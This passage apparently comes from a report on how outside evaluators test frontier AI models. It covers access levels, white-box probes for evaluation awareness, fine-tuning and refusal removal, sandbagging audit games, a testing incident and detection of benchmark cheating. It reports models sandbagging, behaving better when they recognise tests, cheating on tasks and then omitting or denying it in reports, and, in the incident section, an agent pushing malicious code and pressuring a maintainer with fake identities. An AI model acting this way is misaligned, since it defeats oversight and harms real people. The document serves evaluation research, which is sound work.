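The clearest evidence of deeper access concerns safeguards. According to Charnock and colleagues, by January 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had given AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety classifiers. The institutes also received details of the safeguards' design, known vulnerabilities, content policies and the classifiers' scores. The scores show a tester whether a change to a prompt brought it closer to getting through. With only a yes or no, the tester would need much more trial and error. Access to classifier responses is part of AL2, so the institutes had more than AL1 access for this work in at least one respect.

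But the institutes got this access to test the companies' defences, and they may not have had equally deep access to the models when measuring capabilities. A classifier is often a separate program that reads the model's inputs or outputs, so an evaluator could know exactly how the classifier works without seeing the model's activations or even its raw reasoning.

Other partnerships AISI has announced include voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI on security (September 2025), a research agreement with Google DeepMind (December 2025), and a collaboration with Microsoft that includes evaluating high-risk capabilities and testing safeguards (May 2026). AISI's summaries describe the subjects of the work but don't list the model versions, internal data or length of access that the companies provide, though the agreements themselves may cover all of these. In July 2026, AISI reported early lessons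 from attacking frontier companies' internal monitors, so it has also had some view of how companies use AI internally.

The evidence for CAISI is even more limited. Apart from the classifier work, it consists mainly of the joint tests with AISI on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Kimi K3. The Kimi K3 assessment did not name the American models that the institutes ran without system-level safeguards, so outsiders can't link that access to particular companies. According to AISI, the institutes agreed in April 2024 to share model access, so either may have tested some models through an arrangement the other made.

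A company's list of testers can't supply the missing information either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and the firm Frontier Design among the external evaluators who tested the model before release. Anthropic did not present this list as complete, so it doesn't show whether AISI or CAISI also tested the model.

| Evaluation | Access reported | Compared with the levels |
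|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Final and safeguard-free versions, raw chain of thought, questionnaire answers, setup guide | Most of AL1's model access |
| METR on Claude Opus 5.5 | API access for ten business days | Half of AL1's time |
| METR, Frontier Risk Report | Four companies' most capable internal models, raw chains of thought, non-public company information | Part of AL1's model access; much of the information falls outside the scheme |
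| AISI and Apollo on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A week or less before release | At most a quarter of AL1's time |
| AISI and CAISI on Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards | Several versions of the classifiers, their scores and design details | Part of AL2 |
| Apollo on OpenAI's o3 | Editing of the model's written reasoning | Beyond AL1 in one respect |

The table covers only publicly disclosed access. Charnock and colleagues similarly warn that their levels may not match what companies actually provide. Evaluators may also keep their access confidential. METR (2026) restricts the most sensitive facts about unreleased models, including which developer it is working with, to the researchers directly involved, who use only codenames. If METR has published nothing about a model, that is weak evidence that METR never had access to it.

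### Apollo's case for white-box access

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have much more than most of the access in the table. Its argument is about loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Testers looking for this risk want to know whether a model would deceive the people overseeing it. Apollo Research argues as follows:

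1. Recent models can often tell tests from real use, and some behave better when they think someone is testing them.
2. A model may recognise a test without writing this down, so even the raw chain of thought can miss it.
3. Safety training may stop a model from expressing a harmful goal while leaving some representation of that goal inside it.
4. Good behaviour in a black-box test is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in use, and evaluators need to examine the model's internal states.

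The experiment on o3 supports the first step, since covert actions became more common after Apollo and OpenAI removed the model's reasoning about being in a test. It is weaker evidence for white-box access, because the researchers could edit the model's written reasoning without reading its activations. Ordinary API access doesn't allow such edits, but a company could let other evaluators make them without giving them access to the model's internals.

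For the second step, Apollo Research cites Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview. Anthropic examined the model's activations with probes, which are small programs that look for a particular pattern, and with a tool that turns activations into words. It found evaluation awareness that the model had not put into writing at a rate of 6.5%, and awareness that the model had put into writing at a rate of 0.8%. A newer method that also turns activations into words found signs of unwritten awareness 16% of the time.

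These figures suggest that reading the chain of thought misses most cases where a model recognises a test, but they are hard to check because nobody has an independent record of those cases. A probe might instead respond to something common in tests, such as artificial-sounding prompts. If it wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary cases, those errors could account for most of the 6.5%. Apollo gives no error rate for the method.

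Besides reading activations, Anthropic has suppressed internal patterns associated with evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. It saw some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. This is better evidence that the patterns affect behaviour, because Anthropic changed them directly, but the intervention may also have disrupted something else in the model.

Apollo wants evaluators to receive, at a minimum, the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning access, models with reduced safeguards, the relevant tools and the intermediate activations. If a company can suppress evaluation awareness inside its own model, Apollo thinks outside evaluators should be able to do the same. More generally, it proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that the outside evaluators don't need it.

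Apollo's list does not cover all of AL3, since it leaves out gradients and the detailed make-up of the training data. Charnock and colleagues count viewing some activations as grey-box access, but changing them, as Anthropic did, falls clearly within their white-box category.

The EU code gives parity some support. According to Apollo, it already treats activations and gradients as part of adequate access for a company's in-house evaluators, where appropriate. Companies also use activations outside research. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company runs two of its models with activation classifiers that watch for unsafe answers and can stop them midway. An outsider studying how those classifiers fail would need to see at least how they respond.

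The case for white-box access is strongest when a test finds nothing. If a model never lies in a thousand test scenarios, that is reassuring only to the extent that it would behave the same way in real use. For example, Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception in Apollo's tests, but Apollo was concerned that evaluation awareness might be the reason.

### Leaks, costs and untested methods

Deeper access gives an evaluator more information that could leak. Someone who can fine-tune a model and study its classifiers may learn how to get around its safeguards, and a dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan an attack. Even log-probabilities can reveal part of a model's design. A language model computes its scores for all the tokens in its vocabulary from a much shorter list of *h* numbers. An outsider who collects more than *h* complete sets of scores can estimate *h*,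 the width of the network, by counting how many of the sets are linearly independent. With access to activations and gradients, an attacker might recover some of the model's weights.

Charnock and colleagues answer that evaluators can use many of these tools through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. Companies can also give evaluators temporary accounts, log everything they do, have them sign non-disclosure agreements and provide rooms on site for reading sensitive documents. Auditors in other industries already work under such rules. The interface protects the weights well, but evaluators still leave with what they have learned, and one that works for several competing companies may accidentally pass on technical knowledge.

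Evaluators' own security matters too. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, mainly to prevent leaks through conversation and computer systems. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and later searched METR's public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but attackers would have more reason to try again if evaluators held activations or safeguard details.

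A model can also learn about its evaluator during testing. When AISI placed an AI agent in an isolated environment on its research platform, the agent inferred AISI's name, the identity of one of the human operators, and part of the timeline of the institute's research. Non-disclosure agreements do not protect against this. In October AISI described recent changes to the security of its evaluations and said more work remained.

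The main burdens on companies are staff time and delay. Staff have to set up the access, monitor it and answer the evaluator's questions. A 20-day evaluation can hold up a release, and the company may keep changing the model in the meantime, so the evaluators test a different version from the one the public gets. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated contact person at the company and standard terms, so that each evaluation doesn't start with a new negotiation. This would reduce the administrative work but not the delay. A company can start the evaluation earlier on a snapshot of the model, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.5, if evaluators have time to repeat the most important tests on the final version.

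The methods are also immature. Much of the evidence that white-box techniques uncover hidden abilities comes from open-weight models, and nobody knows how much an outside team would find in an unfamiliar closed model in two weeks. Tools that would let an evaluator examine a model without seeing confidential details about it are still too slow or awkward for routine use at this scale. Apollo Research suggests isolated evaluation environments for sensitive work but leaves the technical details to the research community.

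While the methods are immature, there is good reason not to base a release decision on a probe alone. Their immaturity is a weaker reason to refuse access, because outside evaluators have to try the methods on closed models to find out whether they work there. A natural first step would be for Anthropic to let an outside team repeat its Mythos Preview tests on Anthropic's servers. The team could measure how often the probes raise false alarms, and the weights and activations would stay on those servers.

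## Fine-tuning and models without safeguards

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike a better prompt or a larger token budget, so it can bring out abilities that no prompt can. It can also teach the model something new, so the evaluator has to work out how much of a higher score reflects ability the model already had.

Evaluators can fine-tune in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect demonstrations, which are examples of good answers, and adjust the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce them. For a task *x* and a demonstration consisting of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training reduces the loss

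*L* = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the task and the earlier tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This needs no demonstrations, but the model has to succeed occasionally. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 100 attempts has only about a 10% chance of containing a success to learn from.

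### Three kinds of training, and who could do them

Refusal removal trains a model to answer requests it would otherwise decline. It can change a score greatly, even though it isn't meant to add knowledge. A model that refuses 30% of the tasks and solves half of the others scores 35%. Without refusals it would score 50%, if the tasks it had refused were no harder than the rest. METR's 2024 guidelines treat such refusals as spurious failures.

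Agent training teaches a model to follow instructions, use tools and keep working towards a goal. It matters most for models built mainly for conversation. Developers now do much of this training for programming models such as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so evaluators have less to add.

Domain training uses material similar to the test, such as sets of questions and answers in the field under evaluation, an example AISI gave in 2024. This comes closest to what a serious attacker would do, but the result is the hardest to interpret because the model may have learned the subject from the evaluator's training. METR's guidelines rule out training on solutions to the test tasks.

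Which of these an evaluator needs depends on who might misuse the model. Ordinary customers of a closed model can't retrain it, but they may find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the safeguards. Anyone who has the weights, whether published by the developer or stolen, can do all three kinds of training, within the limits of their skill, data and computing power. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data may not be a lasting defence. In October 2026 AISI reported that this filtering was effective for open-weight models of proteins, but would not necessarily hold up against fine-tuning.

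Some companies offer an interface for fine-tuning a closed model. Customers upload examples, and the company trains the model on its own servers. The company can screen the examples and test the resulting model. It is more likely to notice an attempt to remove refusals than training on biology or programming data that could have an innocent use. AISI listed opening such an interface among the changes that might justify retesting a model.

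METR's guidelines also mention insiders as a threat. Employees may already have a version of the model without refusals, so they have less need to train the refusals away. The more important unknown is what capabilities they could add by training it on a dangerous subject with the company's data and computers.

A test without fine-tuning can therefore be adequate for a closed model that has no fine-tuning interface, as long as the company keeps the weights secure and trusts its staff. For an open-weight model, the same test leaves out one of the most obvious things an attacker could do.

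### Stated positions

METR went furthest in its 2024 guidelines, where it asked for at least basic fine-tuning for instruction following, tool use and general agency. But in evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol two years later, it apparently relied on the agent training that OpenAI had already done.

AISI named both fine-tuning and breaking safeguards among its methods in October 2024. Its July 2025 post on its elicitation protocol doesn't include fine-tuning among the techniques it names, but these are only examples, and the post refers readers to a separate checklist for the full set of practices. The omission therefore doesn't show that AISI had stopped fine-tuning models, and its researchers published a series of fine-tuning experiments five months after the post.

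The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice. It also asks those who tried jailbreaks to describe the methods and how well they worked. The Network's section on elicitation covers prompts and settings but does not require fine-tuning. This suits its audience, which includes new evaluators with little money who run existing benchmarks on models they may be able to access only through a commercial provider. However, an evaluator testing an open-weight model can follow the guidance without fine-tuning the model as an attacker would.

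Apollo Research includes fine-tuning and models with reduced safeguards in the minimum access it wants for outside evaluators. This recommendation covers what companies should offer and doesn't commit Apollo to fine-tuning in every evaluation. CAISI's position is harder to judge from its work. Its joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3 describes no fine-tuning, but the weights weren't public yet, so the assessment is little evidence of what CAISI would do with a model it could download.

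### Models with a known hidden ability

METR's guidelines suggest checking a whole evaluation with password-locked models, which show their full performance only when given a password. Researchers have also used these models to compare elicitation methods. They try to recover the full performance without the password, and use the password only to check the result.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden ability, even if the demonstrations came from a narrow subject. When the researchers could judge the answers but had no demonstrations, reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably.

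A simple password lock may be too easy to break, so *The Elicitation Game* (ICML 2025) added a harder version based on circuit breaking. Circuit breaking trains the model's internal representations to differ when the password is missing, whereas ordinary locking trains only the output, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

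*The Elicitation Game* compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which alters a model's internal activations as it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of locked model, while steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it in the circuit-broken model. Combining techniques also seemed to help. The paper recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators can use it.

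The multiple-choice result is a reason not to fine-tune by default, since prompting takes far fewer resources. But evaluators can't know beforehand whether prompting will be enough. If it fails, the model may lack the ability or may need fine-tuning to show it. In the programming task, a tester who stopped at prompting would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the ability.

### AISI's auditing game

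In those studies, the researchers knew that the model was performing below its ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether evaluators could detect this without being told.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models. It trained two of them to sandbag by imitating a much weaker model unless they received a password. The other three performed as well as they could, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to arouse suspicion. A blue team of similar size then had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. The blue team could compare the five models with a small model that it knew to be safe.

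The rules required each sandbagger to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one test, by a statistically significant margin. The other models could score no more than five points below the models they came from. To win, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for both sandbaggers and at 50% or less for the rest, and support its accusations with clear evidence.

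The game had two phases. In the first, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune them, using up to 16 demonstrations per test from a stronger model.

| Model | What the red team had done | Blue team's estimate before training | Estimate after training |
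|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Made it sandbag on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Made it sandbag only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Made it switch languages now and then | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Made it overuse double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Padded a small model to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got only Oak right in the first phase, and partly for the wrong reason, because it was most suspicious of Oak's results on a reasoning test where Oak wasn't sandbagging. It also said Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. With training, it correctly identified Cedar as sandbagging and cleared Maple, but it changed its mind about Oak, which left it with two right out of five. The team's estimates are probably more extreme than its real beliefs, since the rules rewarded confidence.

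Fine-tuning worked much better as elicitation than this score suggests. The blue team usually trained a model on one correct transcript from the test it was taking, which recovered all of Cedar's hidden performance. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises, but when the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

Oak's password raised the same score by only 13 points, so most of the improvement from training did not come from undoing the sandbagging. The demonstration may have taught Oak how to do the exercises, or brought out ability that it had failed to show for reasons other than sandbagging. Training also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging. Baobab gained ten points on a set of difficult science questions, which led the blue team to keep accusing it of sandbagging. On noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly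 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could copy the winning moves from the demonstration.

These gains may be partly due to selection, because the blue team trained for many passes over the single transcript and kept the version that did best on the test itself. Luck could account for part of a ten-point gain, as it could when choosing the best of several prompts.

Taylor and colleagues compared ten methods in all, some of them only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging.

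| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar; raised false alarms about other models |
| Prompting for better performance | Helped some ordinary models more than Cedar |
| Having the model write the user's side of a conversation | Unreliable |
| Probes for deception | Pointed to Cedar; double negatives set off false alarms |
| Probes for sandbagging | About as useful as probes for deception |
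| Adding noise to the weights | Raised scores by about 9% where models sandbagged and 4% where they didn't |
| Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into interpretable features | Found some suspicious features, of uncertain value |
| Training on the tested task | Recovered the hidden performance of both sandbaggers |
| Training on a different task | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training to remove refusals | Raised no model's score |

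The last two results matter most for ordinary capability tests. Training on a different task failed with Oak because Oak sandbagged so selectively. This limits how far evaluators can rely on the 2024 finding that demonstrations from a narrow subject are often enough. An evaluator who fears selective sandbagging has to train the model on the kind of task they are worried about.

Refusal removal almost eliminated refusals, but scores on most tests fell. Taylor and colleagues point out that some earlier studies had recovered hidden abilities this way, often with training examples closer to the tests. Their own result means that a model without safeguards may still hide what it can do. It also gives evaluators who remove a model's refusals themselves a reason to check that it hasn't lost other abilities.

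Someone who wants a capability score may not need to know whether a model was sandbagging, as long as training brings its performance up to the true level. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train models on the tested tasks to remove any sandbagging. This is sensible where good demonstrations exist, but open-ended research may have none, and training a reasoning model to copy another model's transcripts could disrupt how it works.

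The experiment was also small. Both sandbaggers came from the same Llama model, and only one blue team took part. The red team trained the password locks directly into the weights, which may make them easier to remove than sandbagging by a model with its own reasons to underperform. Such a model could perform well whenever it suspected it was being trained and keep underperforming elsewhere. Under reinforcement learning, it could fail so consistently that there would be no successes to reward.

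### Reviewing a developer's fine-tuning

Domain training on a large model costs much more than training on one transcript. OpenAI did domain training on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, and gave it access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model to solve hacking exercises in a programming environment.

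OpenAI tested whether an attacker could train the model to reach "High" capability, a danger level in the company's safety policy. OpenAI's advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model stayed below that level, according to the model card. Because the training took so many resources, OpenAI asked outside assessors to examine its methods and results instead of repeating the work.

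METR (2025), one of those assessors, read a draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from OpenAI's o4-mini after similar training. It made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. Seven of the 17 concerned elicitation, and OpenAI carried out five of those seven, including the four urgent ones in that group.

An earlier model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, which covers laboratory procedures. A new model's ProtocolQA score might therefore decide whether it counted as High. As a reviewer, METR advised OpenAI to train on data more like ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added a set of biology protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. METR also asked how many failures were refusals and how many came from a lack of ability. In response, OpenAI published results for a version trained only to remove refusals, which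 readers can compare with the version that also had domain training.

OpenAI counted nine recommendations as adopted, while METR counted eight. The difference may come from METR's urgent request for clear criteria for High capability, which METR considered only partly met. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them. Readers can therefore see that OpenAI improved the fine-tuning, but cannot check how close the result came to those thresholds.

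The review was narrow. OpenAI would consider only changes it could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain, and it defined the attacker as someone with limited resources. METR did not assess, for example, what might happen if a biology start-up retrained the model extensively and released the new weights for others to build on. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR reports that the approval process did not change its conclusions but led to the removal of a reference to differences between the draft paper and the final one.

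This kind of review is a good use of a small evaluator's time, and METR's advice led to better elicitation than OpenAI had planned. But METR's own standard is whether another team could rapidly and predictably get a better score, and a reviewer who reads transcripts can only estimate that. Other teams could test this directly on gpt-oss-120b once its weights were public, but by then OpenAI could no longer withdraw the model.

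### The incident at AISI

Removing safeguards also creates a risk during the test. The clearest example is AISI's July 2026 cyber tests, in which agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI staff were comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went outside the limits in nine of its 43 runs.

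In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and the institute stopped the runs within an hour. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, but in several cases an alert person had prevented it, and there was no technical barrier as a backup.

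AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not broken out of their test environment. Its monitoring was not designed to track evaluations in real time. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions.

AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour. The incident can't show how much switching off the companies' cyber classifiers contributed, because internet access was also available. A safeguard that would stop a criminal from using a model might also stop the model from doing damage by itself. An evaluator who removes that safeguard needs to replace it with something outside the model, such as network controls and a monitor that can halt a run.

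AISI paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations and worked on such replacements with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber security authority. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that the institute had tightened control of internet access, introduced monitoring during runs and reassessed the design of its tests. Most evaluation work could then resume. The pause had lasted about two months, which is long for an institute that sometimes has only a week to test a new model.

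AISI has continued to test models without safeguards, but it now requires a specific justification for internet access, which used to be the default in its cyber tests. It has also studied this kind of behaviour in simulations, and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The new controls could lower some capability scores because the agents no longer have the full internet access that real attackers have. Evaluators can partly compensate by installing the necessary tools in the test environment beforehand. A model tested in October may still score lower than one tested in June only because it had less internet access. To compare them fairly, AISI would have to retest the older model under the new controls.

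## Cheating, test awareness and deliberate underperformance

Internet access and long runs help an agent show what it can do, but they also give it more ways to get a good score without doing the task. Cheating usually inflates a capability score and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) lowers it, while evaluation awareness can move a result in either direction. In the experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI, o3 behaved better when its reasoning mentioned a test. But a model that recognises a test might also sandbag, or act carelessly because it thinks it is in a toy environment, as OpenAI points out in its system card for GPT-5.6.

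A low score does not by itself show sandbagging. AISI studied 6,390 transcripts from nine models on 71 hacking exercises and found that one model had refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts, typically by submitting the refusal as its answer. This lowered its score, but anyone who read the transcripts could see why. A sandbagging model would appear to try and fail, much like a model that can't do the task.

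Evaluators define cheating in slightly different ways. METR says a model cheats if it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as any action outside the task's scope or against its rules that a model takes to reach the goal by a shortcut, whether or not the shortcut works. Under CAISI's definition, from Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what evaluators want a task to measure and how they built it, and solves the task in a way that undermines the measurement.

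None of these definitions requires intent to deceive. NIST's *Background*, which introduces CAISI's work on the subject, explains that the validity of a measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's. An agent that honestly misreads the rules still produces a misleading score. Under CAISI's definition, a run can count as cheating even if the agent broke no written rule.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

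METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same type of scaffold. In some runs, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed a task's hidden tests. On another task, the model extracted source code that showed the expected answer.

To calculate a time horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Results on the longest tasks have a large influence on where that happens, and on several of those tasks METR had only runs in which the model had cheated. The estimate therefore changed enormously with the way METR counted these runs:

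| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None published |

The first figure, from METR's standard rule, would put GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest estimate is at least 24 times as long. The upper end of the interval for discarded runs is more than five years of full-time work.

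METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The tasks take people between a few minutes and about a day, so the estimates of 71 and 270 hours are far longer than any task METR gave the model. Discarding runs also removes evidence from some of the most informative tasks. The 11.3-hour figure depends on METR having caught the cheating, and the model might have been able to do the tasks it cheated on honestly.

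Suppose a model makes 20 runs on long tasks. It solves 8 honestly, passes 6 by cheating and fails the other 6. Counting the cheating runs as failures gives a success rate of 8/20, or 40%. Discarding them gives 8/14, or 57%, and counting them as successes gives 14/20, or 70%. Only the first treatment puts the model below the 50% line.

An evaluator measuring software skill wants to know how often the model would have succeeded if the shortcut had not existed. With *h* honest successes and *c* successful cheats in *n* runs, that rate is

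(*h* + *qc*) / *n*,

where *q* is the share of the cheated runs that the model would otherwise have solved honestly. Counting cheating as failure sets *q* to 0, and counting it as success sets *q* to 1. Discarding the runs sets *q* to *h*/(*n* − *c*), which assumes that the model would have done as well on the cheated runs as on the rest. That is too generous if models mostly cheat when they are stuck, and too harsh if they cheat on tasks they could do anyway because the shortcut is quicker. To measure *q*, the evaluator has to repair the flaw and run the task again.

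Even without a reliable time horizon, METR judged from other evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

METR believes the amount of cheating depends partly on the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. OpenAI suggests that the cheating may reflect better instruction following and training meant to make the model more persistent. If so, some of the training that helps an agent finish long tasks also makes its scores on those tasks less trustworthy. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

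### AISI's checks

In a July 2026 blog post, AISI reported that all five models it checked, which came from OpenAI and Anthropic, had attempted to cheat. The post's subtitle refers to all of AISI's capability evaluations, but the data come only from hacking exercises, and AISI's blog index says the finding is about cyber evaluations. AISI used another AI model to read each run and label any cheating. It tested this monitor against examples that people had found by hand, and treats the rates as lower limits because the monitor may miss some cases.

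The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of its runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The GPT-5.6 system card, published 12 days before AISI's post, also reports AISI's results but has 12% for Sol and 15% for GPT-5.5, which reverses their order. AISI may have added runs or improved the monitor in between. With 475 runs, a rate of 12% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so if the other models had a similar number of runs, the gap between 11.4% and 12.6% could easily be due to chance.

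AISI saw no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it attempted to cheat, and thinks the details of training matter more. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic tested models on deliberately impossible versions of common benchmarks, and NIST reports that more capable models generally cheated more. Both results could be right, since a more capable model can solve more ordinary tasks without cheating, but any model has to cheat to pass an impossible one.

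AISI could not rely on the models to report their own cheating. When researchers asked about it, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning did not always reveal the cheating either. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because the model itself determines when to reason in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of unauthorised action in 40% of cases.

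*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) nevertheless treats reasoning as especially important evidence, because a model's intent often appears there before it acts. AISI's other tests of Sol, which included machine-learning tasks with impossibly high targets, support this. In its reasoning on those tasks, Sol often described its strategy as cheating, then played this down or left it out when summarising its work for the user. An evaluator who could read only the summary would have missed it. However, a model may also cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

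For all its published capability evaluations, AISI reads transcripts by hand to check that cheating has not inflated the results. This review delays the results. To AISI's knowledge, no model has successfully cheated in any of these evaluations. AISI doesn't say in the post whether it counts a cheating run as a failure, discards it or repeats it. This matters less when the cheating fails, because the run would normally count as a failure anyway.

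### CAISI's search through old results

In late 2025, CAISI published the results of a search for cheating in its own earlier evaluations. It divides cheating into solution contamination, in which the model finds information that reveals the answer, and grader gaming, in which the model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing what the task requires.

| Benchmark | Behaviour | Runs solved by cheating |
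|---|---|---|
| Cybench, hacking exercises | Looking up answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | Looking up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | Disabling checks or fitting code to the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, attacks on known vulnerabilities | Producing the required effect by another route | 4.8% |

CAISI's rates are also lower limits. AISI's rates of 8% to 14% are much higher, but they include attempts, while CAISI counted only successful cheating. CAISI found that attempts were much more common than successes. For example, all 14 models it checked on Cybench tried at least once to guess an answer without solving the exercise, and none succeeded.

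Averages across models can also hide which models cheated. The 0.2% rate on SWE-bench Verified covers five models with 498 tasks each, but all five cases of cheating came from OpenAI's o4-mini. Its own rate was therefore 1%, which is still small but enough to matter in a close comparison with a model that didn't cheat.

CAISI could not have people read every transcript, so it built a review tool, described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Several AI models read each run alongside a list of known ways to cheat, information about the intended solution and the original score. Each model gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases in which the average was at least 5. People then checked every successful case. CAISI deliberately started with models that flagged too many runs, because people can remove false alarms later but never see the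 cases that the models miss.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests that evaluators find and discard cheating runs by hand if they are rare. If cheating affects many tasks, an AI judge can check every run as part of scoring and mark violations as failures.

This division makes practical sense. Suppose a judge catches every cheat but also wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. If 3 runs in 1,000 involve cheating, it will flag about 53, of which 50 are honest. Marking them all as failures would be a serious mistake, but a person can read 53 transcripts. If 200 of the 1,000 runs involve cheating, the judge will flag about 240, of which 40 are honest. Reading them all takes much longer, and automatic marking wrongly fails only one honest run for every five cheating runs it catches.

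Whether an evaluator discards cheating runs or counts them as failures also matters little when cheating is rare. If a model solved 40% of a benchmark's tasks honestly and another 4.8% by cheating, it would score 40% with the cheating runs counted as failures and 42% with them discarded. The difference grows with the amount of cheating, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. CAISI gives no figure for what counts as rare. If an evaluator applied the two treatments to different models on the same benchmark, the comparison would favour the model whose cheating runs were discarded.

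CAISI prefers to prevent cheating where it can. It now runs coding evaluations offline, and in cyber evaluations it limits internet access to installing software and visiting approved websites. It acknowledges that full internet access may be the most realistic condition for measuring the upper limit of a model's ability. AISI, by contrast, allowed internet access by default in its cyber tests until its incident in July 2026.

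CAISI also found that some of its own instructions were at fault. On Cybench it had not told the models not to look up answers. On CVE-Bench it had forbidden them to look up any additional information, although human researchers routinely download and inspect a program's source code. CAISI now allows models to do the same but still forbids looking up working attacks or analyses of the vulnerability. A clear rule also makes the review more accurate. CAISI's tool raised fewer false alarms after the change.

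### The joint paper on log analysis

In April 2026, AISI and CAISI researchers, with co-authors from METR and four other organisations, combined their methods in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes how to search test records for anything that affects the result. Evaluators decide what they want to know, organise the logs, read a sample, turn the general question into specific signals, build a scanner to find them, check it against human judgement and analyse the results statistically.

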